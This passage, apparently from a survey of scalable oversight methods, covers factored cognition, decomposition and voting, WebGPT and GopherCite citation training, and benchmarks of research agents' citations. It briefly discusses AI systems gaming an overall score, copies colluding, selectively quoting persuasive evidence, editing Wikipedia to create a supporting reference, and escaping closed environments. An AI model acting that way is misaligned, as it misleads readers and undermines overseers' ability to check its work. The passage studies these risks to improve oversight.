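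Process supervision is hard to substitute there, because someone has to know what a good step looks like. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip. A program can measure the power use and area of a finished layout, but judging each decision along the way takes detailed expert knowledge. Such judgements are hard for models too. Fan and colleagues tested their method on agents that search the web and use software tools, where a failure may come from a step the agent omitted rather than a visible mistake. Their best judge found the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7% before training.

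## Splitting a task into small parts that can be checked

Factored cognition is an attempt to split work, even work such as a literature review or a plan for a city's buses, into steps that people can judge. Each subtask should be small enough for a person or model to do and check with little knowledge of the rest.

### Why small subtasks looked safer

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) asked how to train a model on a task that no person can demonstrate or judge. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person's quick judgement may be poor, and evidence of how the system turned out would take about ten years to arrive. But a person can break the question into parts, such as usefulness, cost and risk, and then break down those parts. To work out the construction cost, for instance,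 they can find comparable projects and estimate how this one differs.

Their method, iterated amplification, trains a model with the help of a person:

1. The person reads a question and writes subquestions whose answers would help.
2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to predict that combined answer directly from the question.

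At first the model's answers are random, so the person can only settle questions that need no help. Once the model learns to answer those, the person can rely on it for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer too. The model keeps improving as long as the person and copies of it together do at least a little better than one copy alone.

Christiano and colleagues tested task splitting on five toy problems, using a hand-written program in place of a person to split the questions. In one problem, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item lands after, for example, 12 shuffles. The program splits this into two questions, first where the item lands after six shuffles and then where an item in that position lands after six more. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It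 needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program for each task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the researchers already knew how to split these problems, and they acknowledged that the experiment did not test whether people can split real ones.

The trained model also answers in one go, using whatever procedure it has learned, so the decomposition is lost. Ought, a machine learning lab, wanted to keep the decomposition in the finished system. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), it argued for process-based systems, which it defined as resting on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". This approach is broader than training on step labels because it includes designing, inspecting and repairing the parts.

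One argument for such systems was that developers can judge each part by whether it does its own job well, without measuring the final outcome. A capable system then has no overall score to game. Ought hoped the approach would also make AI more useful for decisions whose effects take decades to appear, where no such score is available. The other argument was that a component with little computation and memory has less room to build up extensive knowledge that people cannot follow. Ought thought hidden misbehaviour was most likely where a model could build up such knowledge.

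Ought also expected strong pressure against splitting tasks into parts. Developers can almost always improve a system of meaningful parts on an overall measure by training the whole system on that measure, but the parts then stop having meanings that anyone can check. Computer vision and language processing had already moved to this kind of training. Decomposed systems therefore had to perform well enough for people to choose them, which made better performance one of the aims of the safety work.

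A chain of thought has visible steps too, but the model writes them in a single stretch, and each step can draw on the question and all the earlier steps. A step may therefore rely on something in the prompt that it never mentions. In strict factored cognition, each subtask is a separate call to the model that contains only what the subtask needs. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterated Decomposition* that nobody can verify that a chain of thought was necessary for the answer that follows it. If a separate call receives only the reasoning and has no other information for solving the task, its answer must depend on that reasoning.

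### Summaries of summaries

In the first large test of this approach, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words, although the model could take in only 2,048 word fragments at a time (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). They chose the task because it is hard to supervise. A person would have to read the whole book to judge its summary, which would have made each piece of feedback more than 50 times as expensive.

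A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one in a fifth to a tenth of its length. The program then joins a group of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarises the group. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book. The model also sees as many of the preceding summaries at the same level as will fit, so it doesn't summarise each small part in complete isolation.

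Contractors wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model, and the team used reinforcement learning much as in InstructGPT. The contractors judged each summary only against the text it summarized, so someone comparing two summaries of the same chapter summaries didn't need to read the book. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can often trace it back through the intermediate summaries to the original passage.

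The team evaluated the models on 40 popular books published in 2020, too late for GPT-3 to have seen them in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and more than 15% scored a 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores, but scored much higher on average.

Wu and colleagues also had a separate model answer questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries. On NarrativeQA, its answers scored 21.0 for word overlap with the reference answers, against 32.0 for the best earlier system, which searched the full text. On another overlap measure, they scored 10.5 against 11.1. The model got these scores using the more detailed summaries one level below the top. With only the final summary, it scored 18.5 and 9.0.

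Mistakes accumulated as the model combined summaries, and readers rated the full-book summaries well below the individual subtasks. Some mistakes came from splitting the book. The model summarised one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* as a marriage proposal because a man asks for the heroine's hand, and it was not given the rest of the chapter, which makes clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues also worried that the method could miss details in mystery novels that matter only in light of a later chapter, and slow changes such as growing resentment, where each sign is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

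This was a success for oversight, because people gave useful feedback on a task they could not have judged as a whole. It is weaker evidence that decomposition improves performance. GPT-3 could not read a whole novel at once, so the same model could not be tested without decomposition for comparison. On the BookSum benchmark, the 175-billion-parameter model beat the previous best by a few points of word overlap. The 6-billion-parameter model was only about level with earlier systems, so size explains some of the lead.

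### Where the gains in accuracy came from

Ought built its ideas into Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. Reppert and colleagues, who worked on Elicit, developed a routine for improving such systems. They started with a rough division of the task into parts, ran it on papers for which they had the correct answers, used a record of every model call to find which part had failed, and fixed that part.

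Their baseline already had two parts. A small model ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance, and a version of GPT-3 answered from the top paragraph alone. The table gives accuracy on papers the team had set aside for testing.

| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
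| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers (QASPER) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, but finer splitting explains only part of them. When the baseline was wrong about whether participants kept to their treatment, its answer was usually that the paper didn't mention this. In all 51 of these cases, the ranking model had picked a paragraph without the answer. The team replaced the ranking model with a test that measured, for every paragraph, how likely GPT-3 was to respond that it did not contain the answer, and kept all the paragraphs where this was unlikely. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61%, and then to 70% when they added worked examples to the answering prompt. On QASPER, the same two changes raised accuracy from 38% to 55% and then to 69%.

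Adding more subtasks often did little to improve accuracy. An extra step that pruned the selected paragraphs lowered accuracy on the treatment question from 61% to 54%. For placebos, the team designed an elaborate series of reasoning steps about the groups in each trial, but nearly all the improvement came from asking about every paragraph. A keyword search scored 94% on the yes-or-no question about placebos, close to the full system's 98%, but it described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

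Reppert and colleagues also didn't hold the amount of computing constant. Questioning the model about every paragraph takes many more calls than having it read one, and some of their systems made hundreds. When they put the paper in the prompt, the model scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on what the placebo was. This suggests that splitting the task helped because the model used long texts badly, which is also how the team explained most of their gains.

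Legibility had one clear benefit, which came during development. The developers could see from the record of separate calls that selection was failing while the answering step mostly worked, so they knew what to repair. To see this, they needed correct answers to compare with.

Researchers with no safety motive also found gains from decomposition. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues at Google (2022) wanted models to solve problems harder than the examples in their prompts. They first prompted a model to list easier subproblems, then had it solve them in order, adding each answer to the next prompt. Carrying answers forward makes the method closer to a chain of thought than to Ought's isolated subtasks.

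| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Join the last letters of 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| SCAN, long commands | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| DROP, numerical questions about football | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| DROP, other numerical questions | 74.8% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, problems with 2 steps | 76.7% | 74.5% |
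| GSM8K, problems with 5 or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |

In SCAN, a model must turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a list of actions. The right way to split such a command, or a list of words, is obvious. School word problems, such as those in GSM8K, are less regular, and splitting helped only on the longer ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed if a person supplied the split, so most of the difficulty was in finding the split. The skill also did not carry over between subjects. A prompt that showed how to divide a maths problem did not help with "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

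### Separate contexts and faithful reasoning

The safety argument for separate contexts needs evidence that they change how a model reasons. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues looked for such evidence in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. They call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

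Researchers tested factored decomposition on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In factored decomposition, the model writes two subquestions, one about each band's founding year. Each goes to a fresh model call that isn't given the original question or the other subquestion. A last call receives the original question with both subanswers and picks an option. The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes and answers the subquestions in a single context.

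| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone else's mistake entered the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

For the measure in the middle row, the team had the model insert an error into one step and regenerate the steps after it. With an ordinary chain of thought, the answer stayed the same in nine cases out of ten, so the model was often not relying on what it had written. Splitting the task into subquestions made the model rely on its text much more, even when it answered them all in one context.

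The last row shows the benefit of answering subquestions in isolation. The user's hint never reaches the calls that answer them, so it has less chance to bias the reasoning. When all the subquestions shared a context with the hint, the model lost more accuracy than with a chain of thought. Another test for bias, in which the correct option in every example was A, showed no clear difference between the three methods.

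Factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in a separate context, was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, a positive alignment tax. It was 2.1 points more accurate than having the same model answer directly after a few examples, with no written reasoning. Some of the loss probably came from subquestions that made no sense on their own, which the team saw in the transcripts. Errors in the subanswers also carry over into the final answer when the model depends on them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model using only prompting, and they left open whether training it to split questions would close the gap.

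### How errors multiply, and what voting can fix

Each extra part is another place to go wrong. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of a flawless run is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004%

Now suppose three copies of the model do every step independently and the majority decides. A step fails only if at least two copies are wrong:

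3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of a flawless run becomes (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. With five votes per step it is about 99%.

Taking three votes on each step triples the number of calls to 3,000. If the same calls were used for three complete runs instead, the chance that at least one was flawless would be about 0.013%. Splitting the task into small parts helps because a vote can remove an error before the next step builds on it.

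This assumes that the copies fail independently, but copies of one model reading the same prompt may well make the same mistake. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misleading every copy, the 74% drops to about 27%, and more votes can't raise it above 37%. Voting also lowers accuracy on steps where the model is usually wrong. For example, if three copies are each right 40% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, the majority is right 35% of the time.

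Voting can't fix a bad split either. More copies of the book summariser, all reading the same passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, could easily have voted for the marriage proposal, because the information that would have corrected them was in another part of the chapter.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested the arithmetic on an extreme case. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Earlier research had found that leading models working alone were reliable up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, and that their accuracy collapsed with more disks.

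Each call in Meyerson and colleagues' system makes one move. It receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps sampling answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one rival, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of a flawless run of s steps is this number to the power s. At 99.9% reliability per step, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle and a lead of three gives about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Bigger subtasks would spoil this, because two samples that each contain many moves seldom match exactly, and the cost of reaching a decision grows exponentially with the moves per call.

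The team used a lead of three and a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini. It completed all the moves without an error.

Some errors were correlated. When the team tried 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step failed both times. In the full puzzle, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, and step 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In both of the wrong answers that the team published for that step, the model took the first disk in a peg's list to be the top one, when the top disk comes last. The team reduced such errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 word fragments were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

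The experiment confirms that voting on tiny steps can make an unreliable model extremely reliable. It doesn't test the hardest part of factored cognition, which is working out how to split the task, because people did that. Every prompt included the strategy of alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only other legal move, and a short program could carry out that strategy. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to study execution separately from insight. In a preliminary experiment, the model proposed ways to split multiplication problems and voted on them. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

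They also make a safety argument similar to Ought's. They argue that a model given only one small step is easier to confine and audit, that independent copies have less opportunity to collude, and that weaker models can do most of the work. They did not test these claims. Agreement between copies is a poor substitute for checking. A program can verify a Hanoi solution, but in a task with no such program, the copies may all vote for the same wrong answer.

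### Delegation between models at equal cost

By 2026 it is common for a lead model to divide a job, send the parts to other models with their own contexts, and combine their results. This resembles factored cognition, but the lead model chooses the parts, which can be large, and another model may work on one for a long time before returning a result. Ought's safety argument was about components small enough for people to understand, so it doesn't automatically apply to these systems.

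These systems also tend to use far more computation than a single model, which makes their higher scores hard to interpret. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) frames the fair comparison as one between giving the whole budget to one model (scaling up) and sharing it among many (scaling out).

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made that comparison with three families of models, on questions that require combining several facts. They gave the single model and the teams the same number of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model writes while reasoning, and the single model matched or beat the teams. They conclude that many reported advantages of teams come from uncounted extra computation and effects of context.

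Their explanation uses a result from information theory, the data processing inequality, which says that processing a message cannot add information about its original subject. When one model reports to another, the report therefore cannot add information about the original material, and it may leave out something the second model needed. A single model that sees everything has at least as much information to work with, provided it uses a long context well. If it doesn't, splitting the material can help. That fits the older results, since GPT-3 could not take in a novel and Elicit's model overlooked facts in long papers.

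*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found a small advantage for teams of models. With budgets of up to about 20 times the compute of one chain of thought, a majority vote over ten chains from one model reached 68.7%. A debate, in which four copies of a model read one another's answers and revised their own, reached 70.0%. A system that combined answers from five different models over several rounds reached 71.4%. Its 2.7-point lead over the majority vote may partly reflect the variety of models, since different models are less likely to share mistakes. In both team methods, every model works on the whole question, so the gains support consulting several models rather than splitting up the task.

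On ordinary questions, splitting a task gains between zero and about three points when budgets are equal. It does better in software verification, where a program must come with a proof that it meets its specification. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that divides such a problem into subgoals for several agents. With GPT-5, giving more calls to one run of the system was better than starting a second, independent run until the first had used about 1,200 calls. For agents working in sequence, that point came at about 22 calls. A likely reason for the difference is that a proof checker can confirm a finished subgoal, so other agents can build on it without inheriting a hidden error.

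## Answering from web pages with quoted references

No program can confirm most answers about history, health or language the way a proof checker can confirm a finished subgoal. People can research each answer, but this is slow and they may reach different conclusions. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, copied passages and cited them in its answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues required these references in *WebGPT* so that people could judge an answer's accuracy more easily.

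### Practice for aligning stronger systems

Jacob Hilton, one of the project's four leaders, explained part of the motivation in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He wanted a research goal that looked achievable within a few years but posed similar problems to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The goal was a language model that is useful for many tasks, performs as well as the best models of its time, and rarely states "negligent falsehoods".

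A falsehood is negligent if it was "unacceptably likely to be false" and the system could feasibly have known that. If a model gives the wrong population for a village that appears in no source it has seen, its only fault is not admitting that it doesn't know. If it repeats a superstition that its training text debunks many times, it had the information to avoid the mistake. Hilton calls negligent falsehoods a clear alignment failure, whereas falsehoods in general more often reflect a lack of capability. Bowman and colleagues draw a similar distinction between capability and alignment.

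Like an aligned AGI, a truthful model would have to keep up with its competitors and fail very rarely. Hilton suggested a rough target: 99.9% of its unhedged claims in ordinary use should be free of negligent falsehoods. The model would also need better supervision than people's simple approval, which Hilton thought was already showing signs of failing as a training target in WebGPT.

Web search gives a model information it didn't have, so it mainly adds capability. Hilton accepted some work of this kind as long as it did not become the main focus, and pointed out that retrieval had let people oversee models in a new way, by checking answers against references.

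### How WebGPT worked

WebGPT used a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, part of the current page, its past actions, the passages it had quoted so far and the number of actions left. It replied with one command:

- search Bing for a phrase
- follow a link or go back
- find a phrase on the page, scroll, or return to the top
- quote a passage
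- stop and answer, or stop without answering because the question is nonsense or controversial

Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only memory of what it had done. In one example, where the question is how to train crows to bring gifts, the summary lists a search, a click on a page called "Gifts From Crows", a quotation and a return to the search results.

The quote command worked only if the text appeared on the page. The program then stored the passage with the page's title and domain. Browsing ended when the model chose to stop, reached the action limit (100 in the main tests) or collected the maximum amount of quoted text. The model then received only the question and the quotations, and wrote its answer. This resembles factored cognition, because the answering step doesn't see the rest of the browsing. But GPT-3 could still add information from its pretraining.

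GPT-3 could not use the browser commands without training, so contractors demonstrated them by answering 6,209 questions with a graphical version of the browser. Most questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The browser blocked Reddit and Quora so that the model could not copy existing answers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations. It also collected 21,548 comparisons, in which a contractor chose between two model-written answers to the same question. Demonstrations took about 15 minutes each and comparisons about 10, for a total of roughly 5,000 hours.

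The team trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons, using the same kind of score as InstructGPT. The best system used the 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64, and the model repeated its web research for each of the 64 attempts.

### References as an oversight device

The team asked contractors comparing two answers to rate the trustworthiness of each source an answer relied on, mark how well the sources supported each claim, and then choose the better answer. Contractors did not have to research the subject themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. For most of the project, contractors had to complete the intermediate steps in only a tenth of comparisons, and the team trained the reward model only on their final choices.

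Nakano and colleagues argue that quoted references make feedback more accurate and consistent, because people can judge whether a source supports a claim more easily than whether the claim is true. Contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. The team gave no agreement rate for the same task without references, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

References also changed what people judged. Contractors could check whether the quoted sources supported an answer, but they had to trust that the sources were right and that the model had not left out contrary evidence.

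### How good the answers were

On ELI5 questions kept out of training, contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Both sets of answers included references, and contractors judged them by the same detailed criteria.

The team also compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers. Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so the team removed the references from WebGPT's. It hired new contractors, gave them only brief instructions and told them to check doubtful claims with a search engine. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. The best earlier system, which used far less computing, was preferred 23% of the time.

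Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56% result than on the comparison with Reddit answers. Without references, accuracy is hard to judge even with a search engine. WebGPT's style also differed from Reddit's, and many questions on the forum attract only a few low-effort answers.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures at all three model sizes, but did worse than people. The comparison with GPT-3 is less reliable because human raters scored WebGPT's answers, while an automatic metric scored GPT-3's. The team accidentally left about 3% of WebGPT's answers empty when shortening them, and these counted as true but uninformative.

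When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and people might be angry with you. But WebGPT also quoted unreliable pages, and it told one questioner that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

### What search added and what feedback added

WebGPT combined web search with human feedback, and three of the team's experiments help to separate them.

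| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on TriviaQA, with and without WebGPT's output | Browsing, learned by imitation alone | Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 69.5% |
| WebGPT after reinforcement learning against imitation alone, one answer each | Feedback used to train the generator | Preferred 58% of the time |
| Best-of-64 against one answer from imitation alone | Feedback used for selection, with 64 times as many attempts | Preferred 68% of the time |

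TriviaQA is a set of short trivia questions. The team used a version of WebGPT trained only on demonstrations. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 trivia questions to extract a short answer from WebGPT's long one, and fine-tuned another copy without WebGPT's output. Using WebGPT's output raised accuracy by nearly 11 points without a reward model. On questions that didn't overlap with the training set, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 52.4%.

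In each of the other two comparisons, both systems could browse, so the preferences measure what feedback added to search. The 58% figure shows a modest improvement in the generator itself. The 68% figure combines better selection with much more computation, and the team did not test another way of choosing among 64 answers. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 helped little, perhaps because it made the answers less varied.

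Without feedback, the system would probably have lost to the demonstrators more often than it won. With feedback, it won 56% of the time against the demonstrators and 68% against imitation alone. If log odds of preference add up, as the reward model's scoring assumes, imitation alone would beat the demonstrators only about 37% of the time. By comparison, doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13, equivalent to being preferred about 53% of the time.

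### Retrieval systems built for performance

Researchers without a stated safety goal had already shown that retrieval improves answers. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, started from the problem that a network has to keep growing to store more facts. Their system at Google looked up passages from Wikipedia while it learned to fill in missing words. With x as the input, y as the missing words and z as a retrieved passage, its prediction is

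p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) × p(z | x)

The system weights the prediction it makes with each passage by the probability of retrieving that passage, and adds the results. Nobody has to label which passages are useful, because training raises a passage's relevance score if the passage gives the right words a higher probability than this weighted average. For example, if the system considers two passages equally relevant, and the right word has a probability of 0.8 with the first and 0.2 with the second, the average is 0.5. Training then raises the first passage's score and lowers the second's.

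REALM correctly answered 40.4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 34.5% for a model more than 30 times larger that relied on memory. Guu and colleagues also mentioned interpretability as a benefit, because users need to know where an answer came from before they can trust it.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave retrieved passages to a model that writes free text, a method now known as RAG. RAG scored 44.5% on Natural Questions. People also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, each with one clue from RAG and one from a model without retrieval. They judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other model's in 7.1%. The team did not train RAG on human preferences.

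RAG's knowledge is also easier to update because developers can replace the document collection without retraining the model. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes how later systems extended the approach to much larger collections and how one of them, RETRO, matched models with more parameters.

The general benefit of retrieval therefore can't be credited to WebGPT. WebGPT added a model that chose its own searches and followed links, along with quotations that helped people give feedback. Hilton thought a version built purely for capability would have focused much less on that feedback.

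### GopherCite and the difference between supported and true

DeepMind published a similar system, GopherCite, in March 2022. It also had links to safety research, as one of its developers, Geoffrey Irving, led DeepMind's scalable alignment team (Filan 2022, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a podcast interview). The announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues 2022), illustrates the problem the system was meant to solve with a question about how often Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics. DeepMind's language model Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, while GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage giving 1932 and 1980.

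GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search rather than browsing. It read long extracts from the results and wrote an answer with one supporting quotation, which a program restricted to text that appeared word for word in the source. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that the answer was true. The table gives the share of answers that met both conditions.

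| System | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on highly rated examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best-of-64 (best-of-16 on ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human answer with evidence | 83.5% | no comparable figure |

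All four versions of GopherCite used search results, so the differences between them come from feedback and, in the best-of-N rows, extra attempts. Each figure has a margin of error of about six to eight points. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest reward model scores, the best results rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5.

These gains were in giving answers that people can check, and they did not extend to truthfulness on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers there plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true, compared with 31.0% for plain Gopher. Gopher's lead came from true but uninformative answers. The two systems were almost level on answers that were both true and informative, at 22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher.

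When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, citing a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues point out that a system required to quote has trouble with such questions because few web pages say that Red Bull doesn't give people wings. GopherCite did well on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, which many pages debunk.

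WebGPT may have scored much higher than GopherCite on TruthfulQA partly because OpenAI's instructions asked contractors to consider whether a source was trustworthy, while GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. The two systems also had different base models and raters, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Objections to citing and browsing

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues raised the main objections to WebGPT themselves, noting that citations can make an answer look more authoritative than it deserves. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but readers might be more likely to believe the ones it did make. OpenAI warned that this "air of authority" could hide basic errors. The team suggested documenting the system's limitations and called for further research, but did not measure how much readers relied on the citations.

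Training on human judgements of quoted evidence also rewards a model for choosing persuasive quotations. A model can quote a real study that supports its claim and leave out several that failed to replicate it. WebGPT already tended to accept the assumptions in a question. In a small test of 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, it seemed to give inaccurate answers more often when the question assumed the false belief, as in "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" It still rejected such beliefs more often than it endorsed them, and larger models rejected them more often than smaller ones.

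Hilton proposed solving this problem with better supervision. Models could debate a claim by looking for evidence for and against it, with a person judging between them, or they could write critiques of answers. Hilton thought that future models, trained with WebGPT's methods plus some form of debate and deliberate attempts to provoke errors, could reach the truthfulness target without a fundamental new insight. The WebGPT experiments did not test debate or critiques, so his proposal was a research plan and did not show that the problem was solvable.

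The third objection is that a model that learns by using the live web might learn to act on it as well as read it. WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links. If it could also fill in forms, it might edit a Wikipedia page to create a reliable-looking reference, and reinforcement learning would probably reward this if it worked. WebGPT's developers considered the risk very low, but argued that more capable models should require stronger evidence that giving them web access is safe.

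Hilton took this concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak. Hilton argued that more capable models need less access to do harm, so restrictions would have to be severe to make a real difference, and severe restrictions would greatly hinder research. Working with weak models could also expose problems while the stakes were low and help organisations learn to assess such risks. If the danger did turn out to be serious, researchers could pursue truthfulness with less interaction with the outside world. Hilton did think researchers should consider carefully before training models on tasks that require real effects on the world.

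The first of these replies can support the opposite conclusion, since strict limits may be justified if a capable model can do harm with very little access. Hilton also discussed the argument that a habit of giving models web access would make matters worse during a possible period when AI could do serious damage but could not yet escape from a closed environment. Hilton did not find this persuasive, and the disagreement depends largely on how long such a period would last and how well closed environments would contain AI.

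### How well today's research agents cite their sources

Today's deep research agents write long reports from many web pages. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes them as having just three tools, for searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. This basic design has nothing like WebGPT's quote command, so an agent can cite a page without identifying a passage, and the reader has to find the evidence. Some products, however, such as Anthropic's citation tool for developers, point to the exact place in a source document.

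In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For each cited claim, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Links that work | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
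| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Citations can give an answer authority it hasn't earned. A reader who clicks on one will nearly always find a working page about the right subject, but for several of these models the page fails to support the claim about half the time. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores do not describe the best systems of late 2026.

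More searching made the citations worse. With at most two tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, the figures fell to 17% and 58%, though the links and the relevance of the cited pages remained almost as good. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models lose track of which claim came from which source as they gather more material. More searching therefore makes a system's report harder to verify, even though the system may know more.

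The scoring method may exaggerate the failures. After the team had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements, a language model judged whether the citations supported the text, counting uncertain cases as unsupported. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the citation may not have been meant to cover.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark based on requests from users of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The DRACO scores show that factual accuracy and citation quality, which WebGPT's references were meant to improve,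 remain weak points even in systems that search extensively. They don't show that agents got worse, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules.

Part of the difficulty comes from dividing the work among several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone, because each agent passes on its own version of what it read. It traced citation errors through three open research systems. In the system built on a smaller model, agents invented information at every stage. In the two built on stronger models, the main problem was citation errors by the lead agent, which assembles the final report. The report can therefore cite a page that doesn't support a claim, even if the claim is true and an agent has read a page that does support it.

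## Models that criticise and revise their own work

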